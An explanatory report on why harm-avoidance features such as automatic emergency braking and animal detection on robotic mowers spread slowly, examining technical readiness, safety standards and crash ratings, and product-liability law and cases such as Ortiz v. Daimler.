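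Tesla's "phantom braking" produced far more complaints, but it was a fault in cruise control and the company's automated driving systems, which NHTSA distinguishes from AEB. About 25,900 of 695,000 cars were the subject of a report, or 37 per thousand. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes cars on fast roads losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within a few seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of the behaviour matched Tesla's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After software updates in early 2022, reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring action, though it did not rule out a defect.

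Software can often fix false positives after sale, so a maker has less reason to wait for a perfect product. But the repair can be slow if owners have to visit a dealer. General Motors began notifying owners about unexpected emergency braking in April 2024, and two years later it had repaired 93% of the 55,755 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026). Until a vehicle is repaired, its owner and the drivers behind it bear the risk of the maker's early launch.

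### When unreadiness stops being a good explanation

Unreadiness convincingly explains some of AEB's early delay. It may still hold back more demanding versions, since NHTSA said in 2026 that AEB had progressed less than expected. But makers do not always wait for a feature to mature. They put pedestrian AEB on most new vehicles, even though PARTS measured a benefit of less than 10%.

The Acura MDX is harder to explain on this view. If driver assistance was ready for the top trims in 2015, it should probably have been ready for the middle trims before 2018 and for the cheapest ones by then, since all were versions of the same SUV, driven on the same roads. Cost or marketing is a more likely reason for the delay. Pickups raise a similar doubt, because Cicchino found that AEB worked about as well on them as on cars, but fewer of them had it.

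The truck investigation shows that one maker's false positives do not necessarily reflect a limit of the technology. Some of the same Daimler trucks used a different AEB system, Wabco's OnGuard, and NHTSA found a significantly lower rate of complaints about it. Results can also differ between model years of the same vehicle. According to NHTSA, the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas had a rate similar to the others.

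A maker can fairly reply that a system that works on one product may fail on another. A car's radar might be too expensive for a mower, and software trained on roads might be useless in long grass. The right comparison is a rival product that does the same job in similar conditions at a similar price. If such a rival has sold the feature cheaply for several years with few missed hazards or false positives, a maker that still leaves it out probably has a reason other than readiness.

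## The view that makers build what the tests measure

One reason proven harm-avoidance features are slow to reach consumer autonomous products is that no test measures them. Makers have to spend money and engineering time on the tests that let them sell a product or advertise a good score. Features that help a product pass are likely to spread, while features that don't affect the result have to compete for whatever money is left.

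Suppose a mower maker can afford one improvement at $30 a machine (the numbers here are invented). A better guard would prevent two injuries a year for every 100,000 mowers, and a camera would prevent five. If a mower needs the guard to pass a safety test, the maker will fit the guard, although the camera would prevent more injuries. People can still disagree about whether the test helps, because without it the maker might have fitted neither.

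A mower either meets a product standard or fails it, so its maker gains little from beating the minimum by a wide margin. Consumer ratings, by contrast, have several grades, and makers can advertise a high one.

### How a committee writes a mower standard

Robotic mowers suit this explanation well because a detailed safety standard sets out exactly what a maker has to achieve. The international version is IEC 60335-2-107, and the European one is EN 50636-2-107.

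The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national committees, published the first edition of the mower standard in 2012. According to the IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), any national committee interested in a subject can help write the standard, as can governmental and non-governmental organisations that work with the IEC. A technical committee on motor-operated electric tools, TC 116, is in charge of the mower standard. A working group drafts the text, the national committees vote, and the IEC publishes the result as a recommendation. The IEC does not certify products. It advised countries to wait at least three years before applying the 2020 changes, because makers and test laboratories might need time to prepare.

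In Europe the text then goes to CENELEC, the regional standards body for electrical equipment, which has its own TC 116. CENELEC's *Business Plan* (2023) explains that this committee checks the international text against the EU's Machinery Directive, which sets basic safety requirements for machines, and writes any changes Europe needs. Once CENELEC approves a standard, every member country has to adopt it unaltered, even if its experts voted against it. *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015), the British edition from the standards body BSI, notes that the UK committee opposed the standard because it thought the 60° angle at which the lift sensor operates was excessive. BSI still had to publish it.

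European makers do not have to follow the standard, which is, in its own words, "one means" of meeting the directive's requirements. But following it makes it easier to enter the market. When the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to CENELEC's plan, makers who use the committee's standards also have less risk analysis to do, because the standards already cover it. A maker who takes another route has to show independently that the product is safe.

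A mower that meets the standard therefore gets the same legal benefit whether or not it can recognise a hedgehog. But BSI warns that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations, and a court may expect more than the test laboratory required.

North America has its own version. In August 2019, a committee of OPEI, the US trade association for outdoor power equipment, reviewed the last comments on the draft and voted to send it for publication as an American standard (OPEI, 2019). The US and Canada now share an edition, CSA Group's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2022), which says that volunteers with different interests try to reach consensus in the Canadian process.

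The membership of these committees affects which harms they consider. CENELEC's plan lists five groups with a stake in the committee's work: consumers, manufacturers, testing and certification laboratories, retailers, and the authorities that check products on sale. All except retailers take an active part, and the committee has a formal link with ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting. The list includes no animal welfare or conservation group. According to the plan, the requirements are meant to reduce risk to an acceptable level and make international trade easier. The plan does not give the number of seats each group holds, so it does not show whether manufacturers dominate. They have an obvious reason to attend, because a single clause can force them to redesign a product.

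### What the mower tests cover

The table lists the main mechanical safety requirements. Most come from SIST's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2021), the Slovenian edition of the third European amendment. The rollover and foot tests come from the first amendment to the international standard.

| Requirement | Hazard | What the mower must do |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction sensor | The mower drives into a person or object | Press with no more than 260 newtons in the first half-second and 130 newtons after that |
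| Lift sensor | Someone picks up a running mower | Stop its blades within 2 seconds |
| Tilt sensor | The mower tips and exposes its blades | Stop its blades within 2 seconds |
| Rollover sensor | The mower starts while upside down | Keep its wheels and blades still |
| Adult foot probe | A foot slides under the housing | Keep the probe out of the blades' path |
| Standing child's foot probe | A smaller foot slides under the housing | Keep the probe out of the blades' path |
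| Kneeling child's foot probe | A moving mower runs into a foot on the ground | Keep the spinning blades from touching the probe |
| Working area | The mower wanders out of the garden | Cross the boundary by no more than its own length |
| Manual stop | Someone nearby needs to stop the mower | Stop all moving parts when a person presses a button on top |

The obstruction test mainly makes collisions gentle. A mower may hit an obstacle with at most 5 joules of kinetic energy, which is the energy of a 10 kg machine moving at 1 metre per second (½ × 10 × 1² = 5). After contact, it must stop driving forwards within

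t = D/v

where D is the distance from the mower's front edge to the nearest point its blades can reach, and v is its speed on approach. If the blades begin 20 cm behind the front edge and the mower moves at 0.4 metres per second, it has half a second to stop. At full speed, that is just long enough for the blades to reach the place where the front edge first touched the obstacle.

The mower then moves off in a different direction. If the sensor still registers contact after three seconds, the blades have to stop. They can keep spinning during a shorter bump, so the housing has to keep them away from whatever the mower has touched.

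Lifting or tilting the mower is more dangerous because it can expose the blades, so they must stop within two seconds every time. Some risk remains even then, because a blade that spins at 3,000 revolutions a minute and slows evenly to a halt over two seconds will turn another 50 times. The UK's objection to the 60° lift sensor matters because the two seconds begin only when the sensor reacts.

The foot tests in IEC's 2020 amendment check whether the housing works as a guard. For the adult and standing-child tests, testers put a switched-off mower on a hard floor and push an artificial foot towards the blades from every side, first level and then tilted by up to 15°. They stop when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons (roughly the weight of a 2 kg bag), the housing moves, or the foot reaches the blades' path. The mower fails if the foot reaches that path.

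The kneeling child's test is closer to a real accident. The mower runs by itself with its blades spinning, and testers place an artificial foot in front of it in up to ten positions, with the toe pointing towards the machine. The foot stays there until the mower moves away, stops in a way that needs a manual reset, or has done neither after 20 seconds. The spinning blades must not touch the foot. A maker can pass with a better guard, a more sensitive bumper or a quicker lift sensor, because only the result counts.

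### Sensing by touch and recognising an animal

A mower with a contact sensor has to touch an animal before it reacts. A non-contact sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, can detect something ahead, so the mower slows or turns away. A recognition system identifies the object, so the mower can keep well away from a hedgehog but brush past tall grass. Recognition offers the most protection with the fewest needless stops, but it is the hardest to build.

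The standard does not require the last two. A draft fourth European amendment, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), defines an obstruction sensor as a device that senses "a person or obstruction" by contact or by other means, so a simple bumper is enough. The 2021 text lets a maker meet the force limits by adding a non-contact sensor that slows the mower before impact. That sensor must respond to a rigid, non-metallic cylinder, 70 mm wide and 400 mm high, that matches the colour of its background and the temperature of the surrounding air.

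This target suits tests of whether a sensor can detect an upright object under difficult conditions, but it is a poor substitute for a hedgehog, which is much shorter, softer and warmer. A sensor mounted 300 mm high and facing straight ahead could detect the cylinder and miss every hedgehog. A heat-sensing camera might easily detect a hedgehog but miss a cylinder that is no warmer than the air. A maker who wants a single sensor to help meet the force limits therefore has a reason to choose one that detects the cylinder.

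The force limits do not ensure protection for small animals either. A 1 kg animal presses on the ground with about 10 newtons, and a mower could usually push it across level grass with less force than that. A bumper that reacts only at 100 newtons would stay within the limits but could push the animal along without detecting it. The part that makes contact can also be as high as 150 mm above the ground, so a low animal might pass beneath it on some designs. Makers can fit lower and more sensitive bumpers, but these limits do not require them to.

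The kneeling child's foot probe is the closest equivalent to an animal test, because it lies low in the path of a moving mower. Some design changes that protect the foot should also protect a hedgehog. But testers hold the probe as still as they can, and IEC suggests a spike at its knee to help. The fixed foot pushes back against the mower, which helps trigger the bumper, whereas a small animal may slide.

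The test probes represent fingers and the feet of an adult and of standing and kneeling children, and none represents an animal. The requirements for obstruction sensing, blade stopping and foot protection deal with people and objects. The 2015 European text covers "all the significant hazards" of the machines but excludes environmental hazards other than noise. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021) similarly excludes environmental aspects. Neither scope makes clear whether injuries to wildlife count as environmental. The standard also regulates the instruction manual, where makers can warn owners about animals, but a warning doesn't improve what the machine can detect.

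Adding recognition may even carry some risk for the maker. Under the international standard, a mower can meet every written requirement and still fail to comply if other features impair safety. An animal detector that interfered with the bumper could therefore make a mower non-compliant, while one that worked perfectly would earn no extra credit. A maker that relies on complex electronics to pass a test also has more work to do. For several requirements, testers introduce electrical faults one at a time, and the maker has to show that the software can handle errors. The standard explicitly allows mechanical sensing, and a bumper without software avoids that part of the assessment.

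These rules give makers little regulatory reason to protect small animals, but that may not be why a particular maker leaves recognition out. A camera that can tell a hedgehog from a clump of leaves at dusk may cost too much or make too many mistakes, and buyers may not want to pay for it. Any of these reasons would explain a mower without recognition, but they would lead to different results if the committee added an animal test. If the missing test is the main obstacle, several makers should pass within a few years at little extra cost. If the technology isn't ready, makers will struggle to pass, or their mowers will stop so often that owners complain.

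### What crash ratings did to car design

Crash ratings offer better evidence because testers have scored cars for decades and added new tests over that time. In 2019, IIHS reported on HLDI's study of four of these tests.

| Test | Introduced | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | The car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its front width |
| Side | 2003 | A 3,300-pound block with an SUV-like front strikes the driver's side at 31 mph |
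| Roof strength | 2009 | A metal plate crushes the roof by 5 inches |
| Driver-side small overlap front | 2012 | The car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its front width |

The share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose an average of 2 percentage points a year on the oldest test and 6 points a year on the driver-side small overlap test. Matt Moore of HLDI attributed the faster improvement to the growing importance of ratings as a marketing tool. This fits the view that makers respond to tests, especially tests that buyers hear about.

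But the comparison exaggerates the change. A share can't exceed 100%, so no test could have averaged more than about 4.3 points a year over the 23 years from 1995 to 2018. If the 2-point figure covers that whole period, the oldest test could never have matched the newest one's rate, however hard makers worked. Engineers also had better computer models in 2012 than in 1995, and could probably have redesigned a car faster for any purpose. Moore's explanation is plausible, but his organisation is closely tied to the one that publishes the ratings, and the two growth rates alone cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of better engineering.

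The cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups that did badly in IIHS's first crash-avoidance tests had not been rated on crash avoidance before, although their makers had access to the technology. The lack of ratings may help explain the poor results, but business buyers may also care less about such features than families do.

A test of one kind of crash may lead makers to improve protection only in that crash. In the driver-side small overlap test, only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits the barrier, so a maker could earn a good rating by strengthening only that corner. The 6-point annual rise doesn't show whether makers did this, because every score in it comes from the driver's side. Researchers could find out by crashing the same model on each side and comparing how well the structure protects the two front seats. If the passenger's side does much worse, the maker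 probably designed for the test, but if both sides do equally well, the test has improved protection beyond the crash it measures.

The same problem can arise with speed. The automakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking relied on low-speed tests, and a car that stops in time at 12 mph may not stop in time at 45 mph.

Even a successful test takes a long time to change the cars on the road. In 2018, 64% of registered vehicles had a good rating in the moderate overlap test, which had begun 23 years earlier. For the driver-side small overlap test, then six years old, the figure was 14%.

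### When a test raises the bar

Defenders of testing can agree that makers design for the test and reply that this is the test's purpose. If makers reliably build what a test measures, a committee can get a missing feature onto every new product by adding it to the test. The mower standard has already changed in this way to protect children.

The 2015 European standard had a foot probe test but none specifically for children. In August 2017, CENELEC approved an amendment to add "an extra foot probe test for children" (CENELEC, *Safety of household and similar appliances*, 2018). The second edition of the international standard, also from 2017, introduced a test for a standing child's foot as well. A test for a kneeling child followed in 2020, both internationally and in a second European amendment (CENELEC, 2020). Member countries had to withdraw conflicting standards by January 2020 for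 the first child test and by September 2022 for the second.

The older rules had to be withdrawn less than two and a half years after CENELEC approved the first child test. Makers whose mowers failed had to redesign them or find another way to prove they were safe, whether or not buyers had asked for better protection. These dates do not show how many mowers needed a redesign. If most already kept children's feet out, the amendment put existing practice into the standard, and only the remaining makers had to catch up.

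Other changes have moved more slowly. The IEC revised its obstruction sensor clause in November 2021. CENELEC circulated a European draft of that revision in August 2023 and was preparing the final vote in January 2026. The 2023 draft proposed giving countries another three years to withdraw conflicting standards. On that schedule, the older rules could remain in place for more than seven years after the international change.

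A rating body can move faster than a standards committee because it does not need agreement from the companies it rates. IIHS can design a harder test and publish the scores, even bad ones. A standards committee has to persuade national members to vote for a requirement that some of their manufacturers may fail. But a standard reaches the worst products as well as the best, because a company that competes on price can ignore a poor rating more easily than a rule that keeps its product off the market.

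For household robots, testers may soon be able to combine the two approaches. iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) summarises a revised European standard that has more demanding tests of obstacle avoidance but sets no minimum performance, so it does not keep any robot off the market. The standard gives magazines, consumer groups and insurers a common method for comparing robots, and a maker with a good detector would then have a result to advertise.

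What a test measures matters as much as who runs it. IIHS rates how well a car lights the road, so ordinary LED headlights could earn its top score. A test that required curve-adaptive headlights would have spread a particular device, perhaps at a higher price for the same view of the road. Similarly, a mower test that required a camera would exclude a cheaper design that protected animals just as well with a low skirt and a sensitive bumper. The international mower standard allows some such alternatives, because testers can accept an unusual design that they judge substantially equivalent.

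An animal test based on results would need an artificial animal that every laboratory could copy. The test foot for a kneeling child shows the kind of detail required, since IEC specifies the hardness, thickness and friction of its sole. For a hedgehog, a committee would also have to choose a weight, a temperature and a posture, and decide whether the dummy moves. It would have to limit false positives as well, or a mower that stopped for every leaf could pass. None of this looks impossible, but it would take time and someone would have to request it.

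The opportunity exists now because the IEC is replacing the mower standard. The scope of the new draft, IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026), covers hazards "encountered by all persons" in normal use and foreseeable misuse. That wording includes neighbours and visiting children as well as owners, but it does not mention animals. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its project for the replacement in April 2024. CENELEC also plans a second edition of the existing European standard to match the EU's new Machinery Regulation, according to *EN 50636-2-107 Edition 2* (2024), a notice from the Serbian standards body, ISS.

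BSI posted the draft replacement on a website where anyone could comment. The page showed no comments, but the count may be incomplete because people can also comment by email. A manufacturer has staff whose job includes reading such drafts, while the people who find injured hedgehogs may never learn that one exists.

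## The view that liability decides, and the dispute over which way

A maker whose product passes every safety test can still face a lawsuit if it hurts someone. If the maker expects to lose, it has a reason to add a harm-avoidance feature that no standard requires and few buyers want. But the feature can also lead to lawsuits, either over its errors or over cheaper models that lack it.

### What an injured person has to prove

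A claim over a missing feature usually alleges a design defect, meaning that the product is too dangerous even when made exactly as planned. US courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Ayres and Kapczynski (2015) explain in *Appendix to Innovation Sticks* that the Restatement's test is whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design". This is much easier to show when a rival product already has the feature, because the injured person can point to a working design with a known price.

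Courts assume that a seller knows whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a mower maker can't escape liability by not testing what its blades do to a foot. It is less clear how much testing is reasonable, and critics complain that past cases give little guidance.

California has two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second, the risk-benefit test, suits technical questions better. The injured person first shows that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

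Makers often defend themselves by pointing to industry custom, meaning what most of their competitors do. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that, in a California case over electronic stability control, an appeals court approved of letting the defence tell the jury that trucks did not customarily have the feature at the time. The court thought this evidence could help the jury weigh risks and benefits.

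Custom does not decide the case, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a standard case in American law schools, tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases and similarly found that courts almost never treated compliance with a standard as conclusive, and that a breach was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. The sample was fairly small, and it can't show what happens in disputes that settle out of court.

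### The maker's calculation

Suppose a hypothetical feature costs $30 a unit and prevents one $500,000 injury for every 10,000 units sold. It prevents $500,000 / 10,000 = $50 of harm a unit, so a jury that weighed costs against benefits should find that the maker ought to have included it. But the maker compares the $30 with the compensation it expects to pay. If only 20% of injuries lead to payment, the feature saves the maker 0.2 × $50 = $10 a unit in compensation, so leaving it out is $20 a unit cheaper.

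A payment rate well below 100% is realistic. An injured person may blame the driver, or never learn that a safer design existed. A small injury may not justify the cost of an engineering expert.

Sales and new claims also matter. Let s be the share of harm that the maker pays for, h the harm that the feature prevents and v the extra amount buyers will pay for it. Let c be the cost of the feature and n the cost of new claims that it causes, for example by braking for nothing. All except s are in dollars per unit. Fitting the feature pays if

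s·h + v > c + n

| Invented case | Maker gains (s·h + v) | Maker pays (c + n) | Worth fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of harm leads to payment | $10 | $30 | No |
| 80% of harm leads to payment | $40 | $30 | Yes |
| 20%, and buyers will pay $25 extra | $35 | $30 | Yes |
| 80%, but the feature causes $15 of new claims | $40 | $45 | No |

Both sides of the dispute fit into this formula. People who think liability helps expect s·h to be large, and people who think it hurts worry about n.

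Delay weakens the incentive because the maker pays for the feature now and for the injury years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $10 of compensation five years away costs about $7 today. Insurance can also spread the cost, but it doesn't remove it. Galasso and Luo (2019) point out in *Punishing Robots* that even a fully insured company loses staff time and reputation in a lawsuit.

For wild animals, s is close to zero because a compensation claim needs a claimant, a person or organisation whose own loss the law recognises. The owner of an injured cat may be able to recover the vet's bill, but a wild hedgehog generally has no owner, and a neighbour who is upset to find one injured has usually lost nothing that a court would compensate. Doubling the damages for every injury would therefore double the maker's incentive to protect people without giving it one to protect hedgehogs.

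### Does judging by custom punish new designs?

Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that courts discourage innovation by using custom as their benchmark. In their terms, this taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy conventional technology, because only a company with a conventional design can tell the jury that everyone else does the same.

This could block a safer product. Suppose a conventional machine causes $50 of harm per unit and its maker pays for 20% of it, or $10. A new design causes only $30 of harm, but its maker can't argue that it followed industry custom and pays for 40%, or $12. The new design causes 40% less harm, yet its maker pays $2 more per unit in compensation.

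The argument is weaker for many harm-avoidance features than for wholly new machines. A mower maker that adds a camera to an ordinary mower can still appeal to custom for the blades, the housing and the bumper. Once a feature is common, custom can also count against makers that omit it. More than nine in ten new US cars now have automatic emergency braking (AEB), so a carmaker that left it out would be departing from custom. Appeals to custom therefore protect slow makers most in the early years, when few products have the feature.

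Ayres and Kapczynski instead make what they call a limited case for "innovation sticks", or penalties for failing to innovate. One of their examples is a 1990 California rule that required 2% of carmakers' sales in the state to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, rising to 10% by 2003. Carmakers owed $5,000 for each vehicle they fell short. Only General Motors had been working on an electric car in the 1980s, and its model was not ready for sale. Electric-vehicle patents rose sharply between 1992 and 1998.

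The example also shows how a penalty can fail. Carmakers insisted they could not meet the targets, and in 1996 California suspended the 1998 and 2001 deadlines because batteries had not improved fast enough. If companies expect the government to give way, they have less reason to do the research.

One advantage of a penalty over a lawsuit is that it needs only a count of the harm, not a claimant. Ayres and Kapczynski calculated deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles for 37 makes of car from 2000 to 2011, counting deaths inside and outside each vehicle separately. Their method links every vehicle in a crash to all the deaths in it, whoever was at fault. If two people die in one car, one in another and two on foot, a third car whose occupants all survive is linked to five outside deaths. It would be unfair to assign blame for a single crash this way, but over thousands of crashes the method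 could show which makes are linked to unusually many deaths among other people. A regulator could in principle do the same for mowers and hedgehogs, but someone would first have to find and count the injured animals.

### What happened when liability changed

Galasso and Luo's review includes a small model of how liability affects research. A technology earns an expected profit b and has a probability r of injuring someone. If it does, the company expects to lose H. The technology is therefore worth b − r·H to the company. Developing a new technology N to replace an old one O succeeds with probability x and costs x²/2, so the company chooses x to maximise

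x·(b_N − r_N·H) + (1 − x)·(b_O − r_O·H) − x²/2

The best choice is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)·H

A higher H encourages research if the new technology is safer (r_O is greater than r_N) and discourages it if the new technology is riskier. Suppose a safety feature lowers profit by 0.1 and cuts the probability of injury from 0.3 to 0.1. At H = 0.25, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, so the company does no research. At H = 1, it gives 0.1, and the company invests enough for a 10% chance of success.

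Medicine provides most of the evidence because researchers can link lawsuits and legal changes to patents for medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied US states that limited the liability of doctors and other healthcare providers. Using data from 1985 to 2005, they found that caps on compensation for non-economic losses, such as pain, were associated with a 15% fall in medical device patenting. The effect was strongest in fields where patients were most likely to sue. Patenting probably fell because doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits had less need for devices that help prevent mistakes.

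This supports the view that liability, including the user's, encourages safety features. A drone pilot who expects to pay for a crash has more reason to want a drone that avoids crashes. But a patent does not show that the invention is used in a product, and the caps did not seem to reduce the number of highest-quality patents.

A lawsuit can have the opposite effect when it threatens a supplier that earns little from the product. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and received a few thousand dollars in revenue from these implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

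Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for other implants with patents for non-implanted medical devices, whose suppliers faced no such scare. The two groups had followed parallel trends before 1990. Implant patents then fell sharply relative to the other group, and the gap grew over the next five years. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly, so the damage fell on the companies that needed their materials. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability if they had no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

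A firm that sells a cheap sensor for a mower or a table saw could face the same imbalance. If it earns $5 a sensor and fears a $10 million lawsuit whenever one fails, it may refuse to sell to mower makers, even if the sensor would prevent many injuries.

Lawsuits against device makers themselves had mixed effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits with product launches by leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, the defendant and other companies selling the same kind of device launched fewer new products. Launches of other kinds of device and patenting did not fall. The lawsuits also seem to have led companies to develop safer devices. For harm-avoidance features, this could mean fewer new models but better protection in the ones that reach the market.

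An older study by Viscusi and Moore, described in the 2019 review, helps reconcile these results. Among large US manufacturers from 1980 to 1984, companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research, but the relationship reversed when those costs were very high. This is a correlation, and innovative companies may simply attract more lawsuits, but the pattern fits the implant case. Companies have a reason to make their products safer when liability is moderate, but to leave the market when it is extreme.

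### The truck in *Ortiz v. Daimler*

A California case tests whether a truck maker can be liable for leaving out automatic emergency braking (AEB). In June 2020, a Freightliner Cascadia truck going more than 55 miles per hour rear-ended Lupe Ortiz's car at a red light, killing Ortiz and her passenger. Three of Ortiz's children sued several defendants, including the driver and Daimler, the truck's maker.

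Daimler had sold an earlier version of its braking system since 2015 and a more advanced one, Detroit Assurance 4.0, since January 2017. It made the newer system standard on Cascadias in March 2018 but still let buyers decline it. The dealer had ordered this truck without the system two months before that change, and Daimler built it that August. The system's list price was $4,324, though one witness put the actual charge at a little over $2,000. Two experts said the system would have prevented the crash.

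The trial court ruled for Daimler without a trial, reasoning that an attentive driver could have stopped. The Court of Appeal reversed in June 2025, holding that one death can have several legal causes and that inattentive drivers are foreseeable (FindLaw, *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*). Daimler had designed the system for drivers who fail to brake.

Daimler also argued that truck makers should have no duty of care when deciding whether to fit collision avoidance systems. The judges rejected this argument because such a rule would protect a maker even if the system were cheap, practical and certain to save lives. Makers must take reasonable care in deciding, but they do not have to fit AEB on every truck, and a jury could still find that Daimler had taken reasonable care. The judges did not decide whether the truck was defective under the risk-benefit test.

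In the ruling, the judges quoted an older decision that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect a product and choose a reputable maker. Daimler had argued that the dealer might have bought a different truck if the system had been compulsory. The judges replied that accepting this argument would let any maker avoid liability by selling a defective product and offering the safe version as an upgrade.

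ICLE, a research group that applies economics to law, asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. It argued that Daimler had developed and promoted the system and let customers choose whether to buy it, and was now being sued for not forcing them to. Other companies might conclude that they should not develop safety features until regulators demand them, although regulators usually require only features that companies have already developed. ICLE cited the table saw industry as an example, where fear of liability allegedly kept a safety feature out of products.

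ICLE is right that an optional feature gives claimants evidence against the models without it. But leaving the feature out of every model protects a maker only if its rivals do the same, since claimants can use one rival's working system to show that a safer design was feasible. ICLE also wanted courts to give weight to experienced truck operators' decision to decline a cheap system. That decision is good evidence of the system's value to the operators, but weak evidence of its value to people in the cars ahead.

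The system costs about $2,000 a truck, so even a modest chance of liability could change Daimler's decision. If each fatal crash cost the company $10 million (an invented figure), the system would pay for itself by preventing one such crash for every 5,000 trucks.

The ruling's legal status is uncertain. Trade groups for carmakers and other manufacturers also urged the Supreme Court of California to review it (National Association of Manufacturers, *Ortiz v. Daimler Trucks North America LLC*, 2025). The court included the case in a list of matters in October 2025, but the list gives no outcome (Supreme Court of California, 2025). If the court refused review, the case went back to the trial court with the duty of care intact. ICLE had instead asked the court to accept the case and hold it until the court had decided a dispute over HIV drugs made by Gilead.

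On August 3, 2026, the court held in the Gilead case that people who took a drug with no defect cannot sue its maker for negligently delaying the sale of a supposedly safer one or choosing not to sell it, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Drug Manufacturers Cannot Be Held Liable* (2026). The law firm wrote the trade groups' letter in *Ortiz*, but its analysis, *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, stresses the limits of the decision. The court relied heavily on the fact that Gilead's newer drug had not completed large-scale human trials or received approval.

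Daimler's system was already on sale, and Ortiz's children say that the truck itself was defective, so Gilead doesn't obviously defeat their claim. If courts applied both decisions to other machines, a maker could be liable for leaving out a finished feature but not for being slow to finish one. That would give a cautious company some reason to keep a prototype in the laboratory.

Courts in other states have reached different conclusions. In July 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Toyota over a 2019 collision. Risk & Insurance's *Manufacturers Not Liable for Absence of Optional Safety Features* (2026) explains that manufacturers there are not strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for injuries caused by the absence of optional safety technology. *Arizona ruling backs manufacturer in vehicle safety device liability case* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the court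 emphasised the driver's responsibility to keep control. Four years earlier the same court had held that federal law does not block lawsuits over missing AEB, so claimants in Arizona can sue but will find it hard to win on strict liability. Courts in Minnesota and Alabama, by contrast, have rejected the defence that the buyer could have paid for the missing safety device.

Carmakers also face lawsuits over the features they do install. In March 2026 a federal jury in California heard closing arguments in a class action by more than 100,000 drivers who said that Honda's collision avoidance system caused dangerously abrupt stops. Honda's lawyer conceded that the system was not "perfect" but denied that it was defective (Varona, 2026, *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*). In a similar case over the Hyundai Tucson, a federal judge dismissed some claims but let others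 continue, including fraud and breach of warranty, according to Law360's *Hyundai Must Face Trimmed Claims On Braking System*. Advertising can add to the risk. Advocate Magazine's *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems* advises lawyers to look for carmakers that promised more than their systems could do.

These cases make n in the maker's formula greater than zero, but carmakers still fitted AEB to nearly every new car. For cars, at least, fear of lawsuits over false positives has not kept the feature off the market.

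### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or separately, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A maker can also be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety while it still controls the product.

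An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but the directive makes this easier. Once the person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a robotic mower, that might include sensor logs and test results that the injured person could not have obtained alone.

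Courts must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In the invented example, easier proof might raise the share of injuries that lead to payment from 20% to 40%. The feature would then save the maker $20 a unit, which is still less than its $30 cost.

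The directive gives less help to someone who complains that a feature was missing. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so a claimant could not prove that an ordinary mower is defective just by pointing to a rival's mower that detects animals. The claimant would have to show that the ordinary mower lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If no law requires the feature, its absence doesn't trigger the presumption that a product is defective when it breaks safety rules. The maker of a device whose whole purpose is to prevent harm takes on a different risk, because courts must consider any failure to serve that purpose when they decide whether the device was defective.

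The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, so a €300 vet's bill could count for the first time where national law treats pets as property. Only a person can claim, so the directive provides no compensation for harm to a wild hedgehog.

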